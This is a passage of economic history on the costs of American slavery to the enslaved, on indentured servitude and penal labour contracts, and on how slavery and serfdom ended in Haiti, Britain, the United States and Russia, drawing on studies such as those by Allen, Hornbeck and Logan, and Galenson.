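The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the American slave population could already sustain itself before the ban. For that reason, several slaveholders did not fear running short and supported the ban, expecting it to raise the value of the slaves they had. Bourne attributes the difference from the Caribbean to a more even balance of men and women, which led to more births, and to a healthier climate and less punishing crops. Sugar was harder on workers than tobacco or cotton. Replacement cost may have mattered too, but the comparison cannot show how much because the regions differed in so many other ways.

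Differences in price among slaves within the United States are a better test. Young children were worth little to an owner, and enslaved infants died at twice the national rate. The gap persisted until age ten. Mothers worked in the fields until the week of the birth and returned less than a month later. Child mortality fell substantially after emancipation. Owners also had an incentive to free people who could no longer work, which is one reason states restricted the practice. Adults in their prime fared better, and their food and housing may have been as good as those of many poor free workers. A higher price therefore brought better protection, but owners still moved prime workers to malarial districts when the profits justified it.

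High slave prices harmed enslaved families. When demand for cotton raised prices in the lower South, owners in Virginia and Maryland had more to gain by selling people there. The historian Michael Tadman estimated that about 200,000 slaves a decade moved from the upper to the lower South between 1820 and 1860, most of them through sales. Another estimate, hard to reconcile with his, is that 84 per cent moved with their owners. Even that implies that owners sold well over 100,000 people southwards in those forty years. Moving with an owner could also separate husbands and wives who had different owners. After emancipation, many former slaves went looking for relatives.

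The price of enslaved people thus gave working adults some protection against ill health and harm by strangers. It did not protect them from their owners, and it gave owners reasons to refuse them freedom and break up their families.

### What the work would have cost with consent

Allen and colleagues estimated how much slavery took from the enslaved. They began with the owner's share of a worker's marginal product, the value that one more worker adds. The US Army rented slaves to work beside free men at its forts, and its records cover 64 occupations at 38 forts. For the same job at the same fort and time, the army paid owners about 18 per cent less than it paid free workers. Allen and colleagues argue that this gap was the cost of the food and shelter the army gave the slaves. On that reading, owners took about 82 per cent of the value that enslaved workers added, and the workers received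 the rest.

The estimate is plausible for the forts, but the forts employed few farm workers, and most slaves worked on farms. Douglass's case gives a similar figure. He earned as much as nine dollars a week and valued his board at $2.50, which is 28 per cent of nine dollars. Other estimates put the slave's share nearer half.

Allen and colleagues then built a model of the 1860 economy, with farming, manufacturing and services in every county. Free workers in the model choose where to live, what to do and how much to work. Owners make those choices for enslaved workers, maximising profit subject to the risk of escape. The researchers removed slavery from the model in stages and calculated the raise in pay that would have been worth as much to an enslaved worker as each change.

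| What the enslaved gain, each row adding to the last | Equivalent raise in pay | Change in US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of how much to work | 361% | −0.9% |
| All of their earnings | 731% | +6.5% |
| Choice of job and place, within the South only | 889% | −2.9% |
| Choice of job and place anywhere in the country | 1,192% | +9.1% |

The last figure is also an estimate of the price of consent. In the model, an enslaved worker receives goods worth $61 a year and earns the owner $276. An employer would have had to pay the same worker $788 to do the same work voluntarily in the same place. That is more than twice the $337 that the work produced, so no employer could have afforded to run these plantations on the same terms with free labour.

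The exact percentages depend heavily on the fort records, which Allen and colleagues used to estimate that a 10 per cent rise in pay brings only about 2 per cent more work. This implies that forced extra work is an extremely heavy burden on the worker. Their calculation leaves out violence and the indignity of being owned, so they regard it as a lower bound.

Free workers lose 0.7 per cent in the model, because freed people move to more attractive places and jobs and push down wages there. The model takes enforcement as given and leaves out the burden of patrol duty, so this result does not mean that slavery was good for free workers overall.

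In the model, GDP rises by 9.1 per cent only if freed people can move freely. In that case 69 per cent of them go to the North, where workers are more productive, and the share working in farming falls from 83 to 39 per cent. If they have to stay in the South, many leave the rich cotton districts for healthier places where they produce less, and GDP falls. After the war, black Southerners moved much less freely than the model assumes. *How Slavery Held Back Growth* (2026), on the economics blog Conversable Economist, concludes that the real effects were smaller than the predicted ones but in the same direction. That does not follow for GDP, because in the model GDP can rise or fall depending on whether freed people can leave the South.

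### A gain that GDP does not record

Hornbeck and Logan used a simpler method to reach their estimate. Let *c* be the full yearly cost of slavery to an enslaved person, including her effort and the loss of control over her life. Let *r* be what the owner pays each year to use her labour, including her keep and the cost of owning her. A profit-seeking owner adds enslaved workers until one more would add output worth only *r*, so each person adds *r* in output but bears a cost of *c*. Emancipating one person therefore creates a gain of *c* − *r*.

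They put *r* at $60 a year, averaged over adults and children, and income on a free Southern farm at $40. Suppose *c* is $100. When one person becomes free, output falls by $20, from $60 to $40. The cost of producing it falls by $60, from $100 to the $40 for which a free person is willing to work. The net gain is $40, which is *c* − *r*.

The difficulty is to measure *c*, and Hornbeck and Logan tried several methods.

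| Basis for the yearly cost to an enslaved person | *c* | *c* − *r* | Gain for 4 million people, as share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for gang labour after emancipation | $100 | $40 | 3.8% |
| The same, plus payment for hours outside work | $180 | $120 | 12% |
| The value people place on their own lives | $420 | $360 | 35% |

The first row uses evidence from after the war. Under the gang system, slaves had worked in groups at a forced pace. Landowners had to offer free workers about two and a half times ordinary pay to continue under this system, and even that was usually too little. The third row uses the extra pay people accept for a higher risk of death. Hornbeck and Logan draw on modern studies to value a life at 150 times annual income, or $6,000, and convert this to a yearly cost at 7 per cent interest.

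Hornbeck and Logan describe the result as equivalent to a 4 to 35 per cent rise in the productivity of the whole economy, or 7 to 60 years of technological progress at the pace of the time. The range is wide because the estimates use different methods. The lowest uses actual wage offers but counts only one of slavery's hardships, while the highest treats enslavement as equivalent to the loss of a life. Hornbeck and Logan defend that comparison with the testimony of former slaves who said they would rather die than return to slavery, but it is still an assumption.

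Hornbeck and Logan find that output falls after emancipation, while Allen and colleagues' main result is that it rises, because the two models differ in where freed people can work. Hornbeck and Logan assume that freed people earn what free farmers earned in the South. Allen and colleagues let them move to Northern farms or factories. When Allen and colleagues confine freed people to the South, output falls in their model too. The two studies' dollar totals are not directly comparable, because Hornbeck and Logan's profit figure implies that an owner made about $60 a year from each working-age slave, against $276 in the other study. More importantly, both studies find that emancipation could bring a large gain whether output rose or fell.

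The South's slump after the war is consistent with this. In the former Confederate states, output per person in 1880 was still almost 20 per cent below its 1860 level. Economic historians agree that wartime destruction cannot explain such a long slump. It lasted partly because former slaves, especially women, worked fewer hours in the fields once they could choose.

### Profitable but inefficient

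Both studies revisit a debate that goes back to the eighteenth century. The most influential argument that slavery was efficient is Fogel and Engerman's *Time on the Cross* (1974). They calculated that Southern farms produced 35 per cent more than Northern ones from the same land, labour and capital. They also argued that planters relied less on force than historians had thought, and that slaves kept about 90 per cent of what they produced. Critics attacked both the data and the inferences, and later estimates cut the slaves' share to about half.

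Stefano Fenoaltea pointed out that if slave farms did better than free ones, good treatment could not be the reason, because free employers could offer rewards too. Slaveholders' only advantage was the power to compel. Fogel and Engerman later put more weight on the gang system, under which slaves did in about 35 minutes what a free farmer did in an hour. They had already estimated that extra output obtained this way cost the slaves $84 million in 1850. After subtracting the planters' gains, they put the net loss to the South as a whole at $74 million, about a tenth of its income.

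Their finding that slavery was profitable has survived. Owners earned 8 to 10 per cent a year on the price of a slave, about what other investments paid. Hornbeck and Logan accept this and agree that slaves produced a lot, but they object that earlier economists studied slavery as a business and treated the owner's accounts as if they were the whole economy's.

Slavery may have harmed free people too. *The Economic Effects of American Slavery* (Bleakley and Rhode, 2024) compares land on either side of the border between slave and free states. On the slave side, farmers used much less of the land and land was cheaper, yet free workers earned higher wages. Bleakley and Rhode infer that free workers disliked living in a slave society and had to be paid more to live there. The result is disputed, and Joseph Francis published a critique of its statistics the same year.

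Hornbeck and Logan's central estimate is that an owner gained $30 a year by imposing costs of $420 on an enslaved person, who therefore stood to gain far more from freedom than the owner stood to lose. In principle, she could have paid her owner to free her, but she did not own her wages and could seldom borrow against future ones. Even if she found the money and her owner agreed, by 1860 the law in most Southern states obstructed her release. Slavery could remain profitable for owners while costing the country much more than they gained, because the people who bore most of the cost lacked the money to buy their freedom and could not vote to end slavery.

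## Indentured servants and workers jailed for quitting

Unlike enslaved people in the American South, indentured servants usually agreed to work before they sailed. Employers needed their consent only once, because the law then punished servants who left before their term was up. Until 1875, English wage workers who had accepted a job could likewise go to prison for leaving it early.

Some nineteenth-century liberals saw nothing wrong with this because they thought a free person should be able to make a binding promise to work, much as he can promise to repay a loan. John Stuart Mill disagreed, arguing in *On Liberty* (1859) that no one should be able to sell himself into slavery, since freedom does not include the freedom to give it up. According to *The Political Economy of Indian Indentured Labor in the Nineteenth Century* (Hui and Kambhampati, 2024), Mill objected to Chinese contract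 labour in the United States on the same grounds.

### From an English port to freedom in the colonies

The practical argument for binding contracts was that poor people could not otherwise afford to emigrate. In the seventeenth century the voyage from England to America cost £5 or £6. Galenson (1981), in *The Market Evaluation of Human Capital*, describes indenture as a way of borrowing this money. The emigrant signed a contract with a merchant, promising to work in a particular colony for a set number of years. The merchant shipped the servant across the Atlantic and sold the contract to a planter or farmer. In return, the servant received the passage, food and lodging, and a final payment known as freedom dues, but rarely wages.

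Servants lost much of their freedom during the contract. A master could sell the rest of the term. Servants could not marry, and a woman who had a child had to serve extra time to make up for the work she had missed. Some colonies whipped runaways or allowed their execution, but the usual penalty was to add several days to the term for each day of absence. Runaways also lost their freedom dues.

Every servant owed roughly the same amount, so those who produced more could repay it sooner. If *C* is the cost of recruiting and delivering a servant, *N* is what the servant produces each year beyond his keep, and *r* is the interest rate, the debt is repaid after *n* years when

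*C* = *N*/(1 + *r*) + *N*/(1 + *r*)² + … + *N*/(1 + *r*)ⁿ

Galenson put each servant's debt at £10 and the interest rate at 10 per cent, then used the terms of actual contracts to calculate what servants must have produced each year. An unskilled man who signed at 20 served about 4.8 years, which implies £2.71 a year. A boy who signed at 15 served about 7.2 years, which implies £2.01 a year, or more than £14 in total for a debt of £10.

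### What shortened or lengthened the term

Galenson tested whether terms followed productivity by using contracts that English courts had registered, partly to prevent kidnapping. One set covered 812 people in Middlesex in 1683–84, and the other 3,187 people in London between 1718 and 1759. Adults nearly always served four years, so he studied servants under 21, whose terms varied more. The table gives his results for London, with other recorded characteristics held constant.

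| Servant | Compared with | Difference in term |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 15 | Aged 20 | 2 years 2 months longer |
| Aged 18 | Aged 20 | 4 months longer |
| Building or metal worker | No recorded occupation | 4 months shorter |
| Able to sign his or her name | Signed with a mark | 1 month shorter |
| Woman | Man | 2 months shorter |
| Bound for Antigua | Bound for Pennsylvania | 5 months shorter |
| Bound for Maryland | Bound for Pennsylvania | 4 months longer |

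Having a trade shortened the term most for the youngest servants. A boy of 15 with a trade served a term 21 per cent shorter than one without. Servants also had to get something in return for going to the West Indies, where the work was harder, more people died and there was little land for them afterwards. When the price of sugar rose, servants who signed up for the islands the next year got shorter terms.

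Demand for labour therefore helped servants who had not yet signed. They could choose between merchants and destinations, and a few could bargain individually. James Corss, a 22-year-old accountant bound for Antigua in 1759, thought the standard four years too long, and his employer agreed to release him after three. The contracts cannot show how much most servants knew about the places they were going to, or how their masters treated them.

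### Why planters turned to enslaved Africans

In the 1670s, estates in Maryland still held almost four servants for every slave. During the eighteenth century, slaves replaced servants in growing Chesapeake tobacco, West Indian sugar and South Carolina rice. Galenson's *White Servitude and the Growth of Black Slavery in Colonial America* describes two steps in this change. Planters first bought slaves for unskilled field work and kept using servants for skilled jobs. Later they trained slaves for the skilled jobs too. Galenson attributes the timing of each step to changes in the relative cost of servants and slaves.

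Servants were expensive partly because, unlike captives from Africa, they could refuse to go. The council and assembly of Barbados complained to the king in 1675 that few English servants would come any more because the island had no land left to give them at the end of their terms. Rising wages in England also made emigrating less attractive. Planters could offer shorter terms, but this made each year of a servant's work more expensive.

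Relative costs can explain when planters switched from servants to slaves, but not why they could hold Africans for life and English servants for only a few years. English servants were subjects of the same king as their masters, and courts at home kept records of their contracts. If a colony became known for bad conditions, other people could decide not to go there. Because planters needed new servants' consent, people who had not yet signed had some protection, even though servants already in the colony could not leave.

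Indenture later declined among Europeans as more of them could afford their own fares. American employers tried to revive contract labour between 1864 and 1885, and some historians attribute their failure partly to the cost of enforcing contracts through civil lawsuits. That explanation supports the argument that employers would not pay for a worker's passage without some power to hold him to the job, but it does not show that the power had to include prison or that the terms had to be so long.

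### Indian and Chinese workers after abolition

As Galenson recounts in *The Rise and Fall of Indentured Servitude in the Americas* (1984), indenture returned in the mid-nineteenth century to bring Asian workers to plantations that had lost their slaves. After Britain passed its abolition act in 1833, many former slaves in places with spare land preferred to farm for themselves or asked for higher wages, so sugar planters wanted workers who could do neither. *The Economist*, which opposed the slave trade, supported Indian immigration in 1861 because it hoped a larger population would force black workers in the West Indies to "labour hard". Indian workers were thus meant both to cut cane and to weaken freed people's bargaining power.

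Hui and Kambhampati estimate that about two million Indians went to the colonies between 1834 and 1917, though other counts are nearer 1.6 million. Mauritius took most of the early migrants, and others went to the Caribbean, Natal and Fiji. Migrants typically signed up for five years on a single plantation, with a fixed wage, rations and a promised passage home. They could not change employers.

Many recruits did not know what they were agreeing to. In 1838 the government in Calcutta set up a committee under T. Dickens to investigate recruitment for Mauritius. A ship's doctor testified that recruiters had told migrants they were going for two months. The committee split and produced three reports, but the majority concluded that recruiters had used "gross misrepresentation and deceit". The government banned this emigration in 1839, then reopened it to Mauritius in 1842 and to the Caribbean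 soon afterwards. Under later rules, recruiters needed licences and recruits had to appear before a magistrate. Some recruiters still deceived or kidnapped people, and a kidnapping case at Allahabad attracted attention in both India and England in 1871.

According to the Dickens committee, indentured workers received eight shillings a month after deductions, plus their provisions, while free workers earned two to four shillings a day. Planters justified the five-year term by citing the cost of passage and training. John Gladstone, a plantation owner and father of the future prime minister, said that new workers would be of little use for the first six to twelve months. Lord John Russell, a leading Whig minister, wanted to limit contracts to a year.

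By a rough calculation, five years seems longer than planters needed to recover the cost of the passage. A free worker on two shillings a day would earn 52 shillings in a month of 26 working days, 44 more than an indentured worker. The passage to Mauritius and back cost about £7, or 140 shillings, so a planter could save that much in a little over three months. If an indentured worker did only half as much work as a free one, it would take about eight months. Food, lodging, training and deaths would add to the time, perhaps considerably. But the committee found that planters also held back one rupee in five of migrants' monthly pay towards the return passage, which came to about 54 rupees over the whole contract for a passage that cost ten.

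Employers and the colonial state enforced the contracts with fines and prison. Under the "double cut", a worker who missed one day lost two days' pay. In British Guiana, an 1864 law made it a crime for an indentured Indian to be more than two miles from the plantation. Overseers also beat workers illegally. The first year was especially dangerous. Of 405 Indians working in the West Indies in 1839, 53 died, including 8 of the 70 on Gladstone's estate at Vreed-en-Hoop.

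The trade in Chinese workers to Cuba and Peru was often worse. More than 200,000 people went to these two countries, and contracts in Cuba usually ran for eight years. Asome (2020), in *Coolie Ships of the Chinese Diaspora (1846-1874)*, compiled records of 732 voyages. He found that recruiters turned to trickery and kidnapping when too few people volunteered, and that some emigrants killed themselves or mutinied at sea. One group of 66 ships in his study lost 21 per cent of its 27,231 passengers. In 1852, recruitment at the port of Amoy led to five mutinies and a riot by local people. Brown, in *The Coolie Trade, 1838–1916*, calls Portuguese Macau a major rival to British Hong Kong in the trade. Portugal closed the Macau trade in 1874. That year, a Chinese government commission collected testimony from more than a thousand workers in Cuba.

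Indian indenture lasted longer and ended while planters still wanted it. The Indian politician Gopal Krishna Gokhale proposed abolition in the viceroy's legislative council in 1912, but the council's majority of government officials voted it down. Indian newspapers then reported the case of Kunti, a woman in Fiji whose overseer had sent her to work alone and assaulted her. Officials dismissed her account, but it became a focus of the campaign. In 1916 the viceroy, Lord Hardinge, accepted a new motion for abolition, and in March 1917 the government stopped indentured emigration under its wartime powers. Britain was relying on Indian soldiers and political support at the time, which probably made Indian opinion harder to ignore, though the plantation workers themselves had little say in the decision.

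### Was it a new system of slavery?

Hugh Tinker took the title of his 1974 book, *A New System of Slavery*, from Russell's 1840 warning. Tinker argued that planters used to owning workers carried on much as before. The migrants lived in former slave quarters under the same kinds of overseers, and could not leave. In his view, their consent meant little because they were poor and recruiters had misled them. Munro's *In the Wake of the Leonidas* contrasts this "emotional" account with Ken Gillion's more "balanced" 1962 history of Indians in Fiji.

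David Northrup and others object that Tinker made the migrants look too passive. Northrup thought most of them had more in common with the free migrants of their time than with the victims of the slave trade. Many were escaping hunger or debt at home. They received wages, their contracts ended and their children were free. Some signed a second contract, or went home and then returned to the colonies, and by then they knew what the work was like. In Mauritius some former indentured workers bought land. Critics of this view reply that the landowners were a minority, and that people with no good alternatives may sign a second contract even when the terms are bad.

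The two sides are partly describing different stages. The second contracts are good evidence that some people judged indenture better than their alternatives, but we can learn little from them about those whom recruiters deceived the first time. A worker who knew all the terms still could not quit without punishment, so his labour was coerced until the term ended, even if he had been right to sign. The comparison with slavery fits conditions on many estates, but it leaves out the value of a fixed term. An indentured worker who survived could leave with his family, and no one could sell his children.

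### Prison for leaving a job in Britain

Workers who stayed in Britain could also face criminal punishment for breaking a contract. Laws of this kind went back to the Statute of Labourers, which followed the Black Death. The *Master and Servant Act* of 1823 applied to most manual workers, while employers who broke the same contracts faced only civil claims.

A worker jailed for quitting could still be bound by his contract. In 1871 a metalworker named Cutler agreed to work for one firm for five years. He left, and in May 1873 magistrates ordered him to pay £11 8s. in compensation, which he paid. When he stayed away, they ordered him back to work, and he served three months in prison for refusing. In November they ordered him to pay another £11 14s. Naidu and Yuchtman (2013), in the web appendix to *Coercive Contract Enforcement*, report that a higher court upheld the November order in 1874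 because he was still under contract.

Magistrates in England and Wales heard about 10,000 prosecutions a year between 1858 and 1875. About a tenth ended directly in prison or a whipping, and a fifth in a fine. Most of the rest ended with an order to return to work or another fairly lenient outcome. But workers who could not pay a fine often went to prison, and the threat of punishment may have kept many others from leaving. Naidu and Yuchtman also examined several hundred cases from 60 districts between 1867 and 1874. Prosecutions for strikes were rare, and in the median district about 70 per cent of the cases were against workers who had left their jobs.

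To find out when employers used the law, Naidu and Yuchtman compared prosecutions in 219 districts over these 18 years with the prices of coal, iron and textiles. Higher prices made labour more valuable in the areas that produced these goods, and prosecutions rose when prices did. In one version of their analysis, a 10 per cent rise in the price of coal was associated with three or four more prosecutions a year in each district of a coal county. Future prices did not predict prosecutions, which makes it less likely that prosecutions were driving prices. Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite this work as support for their labour-demand effect.

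The result is less secure than it first appeared. In *Robustness Report on "Coercive Contract Enforcement"*, Campbell, Brodeur and colleagues (2024) reproduced the original tables and then tried other methods. The findings held up in half of their checks. They were sensitive to allowing each region its own changes from year to year, and to comparing these prosecutions with other kinds, which matters because a boom might bring more court cases of every sort. The link between demand and prosecutions is still plausible, particularly since most cases were about workers leaving their jobs, but its size is uncertain.

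After Parliament abolished the criminal penalties in 1875, wages rose more in counties that had previously had more prosecutions, and began to respond more strongly to changes in demand. Naidu and Yuchtman suggest that the old law had supported a kind of insurance, in which employers paid steady wages in bad years and workers could not leave for higher wages in good ones. On this account, workers gave up some pay for more security.

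If so, organised workers did not think it a good bargain. They campaigned against the law for decades and complained that many magistrates were employers themselves. In 1866 a parliamentary committee acknowledged that proceedings were unequal, especially in mining. Some workers may still have valued steady pay, but they could have had long contracts without the threat of prison.

The British and colonial evidence suggests that high demand for labour helped workers before they signed a contract and hurt them afterwards. High sugar prices shortened new servants' terms. High coal prices appear to have led employers to prosecute more miners already under contract, because employers had more to lose when miners left.

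### Unions, votes and repeal

Workers could influence the law before most of them could vote. An 1844 bill in Parliament would have clarified and extended the 1823 act. Unions and other workers held dozens of meetings and sent petitions against it, and the bill failed.

The first successful reform came in 1867, when Lord Elcho's act made fines the normal punishment. Parliament passed it within days of the Reform Act that gave many urban working men the vote. No election had yet been held under the new rules, so the new voters had not chosen this Parliament, although politicians may have had them in mind. Unions had been pressing for the change for several years.

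The wider franchise is a more likely explanation for full repeal. By 1875 there had been two general elections with the larger electorate, and both parties wanted working men's votes. Parliament had legalised unions in 1871, but a second act that year kept criminal penalties for some of their activities. In the 1874 election, unions campaigned against these penalties and those for breach of contract. The following year, Benjamin Disraeli's Conservative government ended criminal punishment for ordinary breaches of contract and loosened the restrictions on unions.

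Unions and votes worked together, and the timing makes it impossible to fully separate their effects. Many miners lived in county constituencies where most working men did not get the vote until 1884, so they depended on their unions and on voters in the towns. Employers still had an interest in the law in 1874, as Cutler's case shows. Their need for workers had given them a reason to use prison against those who left, and it took political organisation to remove the penalty.

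### Who enforced the rights that remained

Indentured workers had some rights that slaves did not. They could bring complaints to court, their terms had an end date, and in the Indian system government officials were supposed to protect them. How much each right helped depended on whether anyone with power had a reason to enforce it.

Courts often gave workers little protection. In British Guiana, planters won 91 per cent of the cases they brought against workers, while Indian workers won 38 per cent of theirs against planters. J. Geoghegan, who reported on Indian emigration in the 1870s, explained that workers did not know the language of the court or English law, and that magistrates tended to reject the evidence of their fellow workers. Most workers were also defendants, who could not testify for themselves because breach of contract was a criminal matter. Even so, Indian workers had a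 remedy that enslaved people in the American South did not.

Employers also had a reason to undermine the fixed term, since they wanted to keep experienced workers. In Cuba, regulations of 1860 required Chinese workers who had finished their contracts to sign new ones or leave the island at their own expense. In Mauritius, a law of 1867 made former indentured workers carry passes, and the police could arrest those without a job as vagrants. Migrant sponsorship in the Gulf today creates a similar problem, since it has often tied a worker's right to stay in the country to one employer.

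Outside officials could protect workers better when they controlled the supply of new ones. The Danish colony of St Croix received one shipload of Indians in the 1860s. Many died, the British consul reported on their treatment, and Britain allowed no more to go. Trinidad, which wanted the supply to continue, decided in 1870 not to send new arrivals to plantations where more than 7 per cent of workers died in a year. The Government of India had several reasons to act, including pressure from anti-slavery campaigners and later from Indian politicians. It could threaten to stop emigration, which workers already on the plantations could not do, and the threat was effective because planters needed more workers.

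## How slavery and serfdom ended and what freed workers received

Indentured workers had contracts that ran out, and sometimes an outside official who could stop new recruits from coming. Slaves and serfs had neither, so their release depended on a change in the law or the defeat of the people who enforced it. The table compares four cases.

| Ending | Who forced the change | Did the system still pay owners? | Who was compensated | What the freed received |
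|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saint-Domingue, 1791–1804 | Enslaved rebels, while France was at war | Yes, until the revolt | Former French owners, by Haiti, from 1825 | Freedom, then forced plantation work, and later land for many |
| British colonies, 1833–38 | Parliament, after mass petitions and a slave revolt | Yes, in many colonies | Owners, by the British state | Freedom after four years of apprenticeship, but no land |
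| United States, 1861–65 | The Union army, with help from slaves who fled and enlisted | Yes | Almost no owners | Freedom, citizenship and for a time the vote, but little land |
| Russia, 1861 | The tsar, after losing a war and fearing revolt | Yes, in most regions | Landlords, by the state, which then charged the peasants | Freedom, and land they had to pay for |

### The revolution in Saint-Domingue

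Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, was France's richest colony. Nearly half a million enslaved people lived there when a revolt began on the northern sugar plantations in August 1791. By 1793 France was at war with Britain and Spain, which both wanted the colony, and French officials there needed the rebels as soldiers, so they declared the slaves free that year. In 1794 the government in Paris abolished slavery in all French colonies. Napoleon sent an army in 1801 to regain control. Black troops and yellow fever defeated it, and Haiti declared independence in 1804.

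The new rulers still wanted to export sugar and coffee to pay for their army. In 1800 Toussaint Louverture, a former slave who by then governed the colony, ordered field workers back to the plantations under military discipline, in return for a quarter of the crop. Later governments tried similar rules with less success. From 1809 the southern government gave land to its soldiers, and many other people settled on small farms, so plantation owners could not find enough workers.

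In 1825 France sent warships to Haiti and demanded 150 million francs to compensate its former colonists, in return for recognising Haiti's independence. It later cut the sum to 90 million. Haiti raised much of the money by taxing coffee, so free peasants helped to compensate the families who had owned them or their parents.

### Was British slavery already in decline?

The British Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807 and in 1833 passed an act to abolish slavery in most of its colonies. The historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that both decisions had economic causes. He thought the sugar colonies had been declining since American independence. Their soil was worn out, their planters were in debt, and protective duties encouraged them to grow too much sugar. British industry was turning towards free trade and had less use for the colonies. Williams praised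 the abolitionists' propaganda, but wrote that "overproduction in 1833 demanded emancipation".

Seymour Drescher challenged this account in *Econocide* (1977), using British trade statistics that Williams had also relied on. According to a review essay in The New York Review of Books, Drescher found that trade between Britain and the West Indies grew sharply from the early 1780s to the end of the century. The colonies' share of British trade peaked in the early nineteenth century and began its long decline well after 1807. Britain had also recently acquired Trinidad and Demerara, which had plenty of uncultivated land, and its navy could have given it a near monopoly of the slave trade. On this evidence, Parliament cut off the supply of captives while the business was growing.

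Drescher's evidence is strong for 1807, but he did not explain why so many people at the time believed the colonies were failing. The reviewer suggests they may have been thinking of older islands such as Barbados. Planters could also be deep in debt in a colony that was still profitable overall.

The colonies' economic position in 1833 is harder to judge because the ban on the slave trade had weakened them. Between 1807 and 1834 the enslaved population fell by 25 per cent in the newer sugar colonies and by 11 per cent in Jamaica, and the government restricted the movement of slaves from old islands to new ones. Much of the decline that Williams saw as a cause of emancipation was therefore a result of earlier antislavery policy. Even so, the British colonies exported more sugar than Cuba and Brazil combined until slavery was abolished.

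The historian David Eltis went further and argued that abolition was against Britain's economic interests. Britain spent about £12 million suppressing the international slave trade between 1816 and 1865, and its consumers paid more for sugar than they would have if the trade had stayed open. But Eltis kept part of Williams's argument. By the late eighteenth century, British employers had begun to see that higher wages could make people work harder and buy more goods. This may explain why many of them found abolition acceptable, but it does not show that they profited from it.

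Public pressure is a better explanation for the timing. In 1833 almost 1.5 million people signed petitions for emancipation, and signatures for immediate emancipation outnumbered those against it by more than 250 to one. Most signatories could not vote. Petitions did not always sway Parliament, which had ignored a mass campaign against giving Catholics more rights a few years earlier. The Jamaican rising of 1831 had also made slavery look dangerous to maintain, and the Reform Act of 1832 had removed some seats held by planters' allies.

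Slave owners still had enough influence to secure £20 million in compensation, about 40 per cent of the British government's yearly spending. The people they had owned received nothing, and most had to keep working for their former owners as unpaid "apprentices" for up to 45 hours a week until Britain ended apprenticeship in 1838.

### War in America and reform in Russia

American slaveholders were earning good returns, and slave prices were near their peak, when the Civil War began in 1861. President Abraham Lincoln's first aim was to restore the Union. Enslaved people began fleeing to Union lines within weeks, and the army put many of them to work. Each person who fled took labour away from the Confederacy and offered it to the Union, which gave slaves bargaining power they had lacked in peacetime. Lincoln's proclamation of January 1863 declared slaves in Confederate territory free and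 opened the army to black men, about 180,000 of whom served. The Thirteenth Amendment to the constitution abolished slavery throughout the country in December 1865.

In 1862 Congress paid owners in Washington, D.C. up to $300 for each slave freed, but after the war the Fourteenth Amendment banned any further compensation. Slaveholders lost a large part of their wealth, but according to research cited by Allen and colleagues, by 1900 their descendants had largely caught up with families who had not owned slaves. Few freed people got land. In January 1865 General William Sherman set aside a strip of the south-eastern coast for them, in plots of up to 40 acres, and about 40,000 people settled there. President Andrew Johnson, who succeeded Lincoln, returned most of this land to its former owners.

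Defeat in the Crimean War of 1853–56 persuaded the Russian government that the country had fallen behind. In 1856 Tsar Alexander II warned Moscow's nobles that the serfs might free themselves if the government did not act first. His private reactions to officials' reports suggest that he meant it, according to *Does Reform Prevent Rebellion?* (Finkel, Gehlbach and Olsen, 2015). Russian Marxists later claimed that serfdom had become unprofitable. *On the Profitability of Russian Serfdom* (Domar and Machina, 1984) tested this claim using the prices of serfs and found no support for it outside Lithuania.

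Russian serfs gained their personal freedom at once in 1861, but most had to pay for land. Officials set the price by treating a peasant's yearly dues as 6 per cent interest on the value of the land, so dues of 6 roubles meant a price of 100 roubles. The state usually advanced 80 per cent of the price to the landlord, minus any debt he owed to state banks, and the peasants repaid the state over 49 years. For land priced at 100 roubles, they owed 4.80 roubles a year, or about 235 roubles in all. The village commune was responsible for the whole debt, and members could not leave until they had paid their share. If the landlord agreed, peasants could instead take a free plot that was a quarter of the maximum size.

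Many peasants had expected to get the land for free. Finkel and colleagues compared unrest among former serfs with unrest among peasants on state land, who had gained their legal freedom decades earlier. Disturbances among the former serfs rose sharply after the reform was announced, especially where the soil was fertile. Fear of revolt had helped bring about the reform, but landlords had enough influence over its terms that it provoked unrest instead.

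Emancipation nevertheless left former serfs better off. Markevich and Zhuravskaya (2017), in *The Economic Effects of the Abolition of Serfdom*, compared 46 provinces with different shares of serfs before and after 1861. They estimate that in an average province abolition raised grain yields by 16.5 per cent and industrial output by 48 per cent. Army recruits from private estates were 1.35 centimetres taller if they were born after emancipation. Before 1861 a landlord could demand more from serfs who produced more, so they had little reason to raise output. Emancipation gave them more reason to, but the land reform cancelled out nearly half of the gain in yields. It strengthened communes that periodically redistributed land, so a family that improved its plot might lose it.

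War or the fear of revolt helped end forced labour in all four cases, and none ended because owners found it unprofitable. Moral campaigning had its clearest effect in Britain, where slaveholders lived far from most voters and the state could afford to compensate them. Compensation went to owners who still had political influence, as British planters and Russian landlords did. American slaveholders had just lost theirs through military defeat. French planters received money only once France could threaten Haiti. Freed people gained more land without paying for it in Haiti, where they had their own army, than in the other three cases.

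### Taking away the alternatives in the West Indies

When apprenticeship ended in August 1838, at least half the workers in many British colonies left the plantations within weeks. Many were back by spring for lack of other work, but they could now ask for higher wages. Pay stayed high until about 1845, then fell to its earlier level by 1848. *Outside Options, Coercion, and Wages* (Dippel, Greif and Trefler, 2015) attributes the fall to the planters' use of the law. Planters could no longer force people to work for them, but they still controlled the colonial assemblies and courts, and could use them to make it hard to earn a living anywhere else.

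Many workers lived in cottages on the estates and grew food on plots nearby. If they left mid-season or refused long hours at harvest, the planter could evict them and destroy their crops. Governments kept public land off the market, priced it too high or sold it only in large lots. In Trinidad the Crown owned 83 per cent of the land. Taxes were often heavier on small plots than on large estates, and after 1869 Jamaica repossessed 18,000 acres from smallholders who had not paid. Magistrates, many of them former overseers, treated trespass as theft, so a person could go to jail for setting foot on an abandoned estate.

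In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, an employer threatens to harm workers who refuse his offer. Here, planters reduced what workers could earn after they had refused. Dippel and colleagues describe the resulting wage with a formula that can be written as

wage = (1 − *θ*)*S* + *θ*(*F* − *C*)

where *S* is the value of the sugar a worker produces, *F* is what he could earn on spare land if the law left him alone, and *C* is how much legal coercion takes off that amount. The planter's bargaining strength, *θ*, lies between 0 and 1. Suppose that *S* is 20 shillings, *F* is 12, *C* is 6 and *θ* is one half. The wage is 13 shillings. If the price of sugar falls and *S* drops to 16, the wage falls to 11. But if planters then stop policing the spare land, so that *C* is zero, the wage rises to 14. The worker earns more than at the start, although his sugar is worth less.

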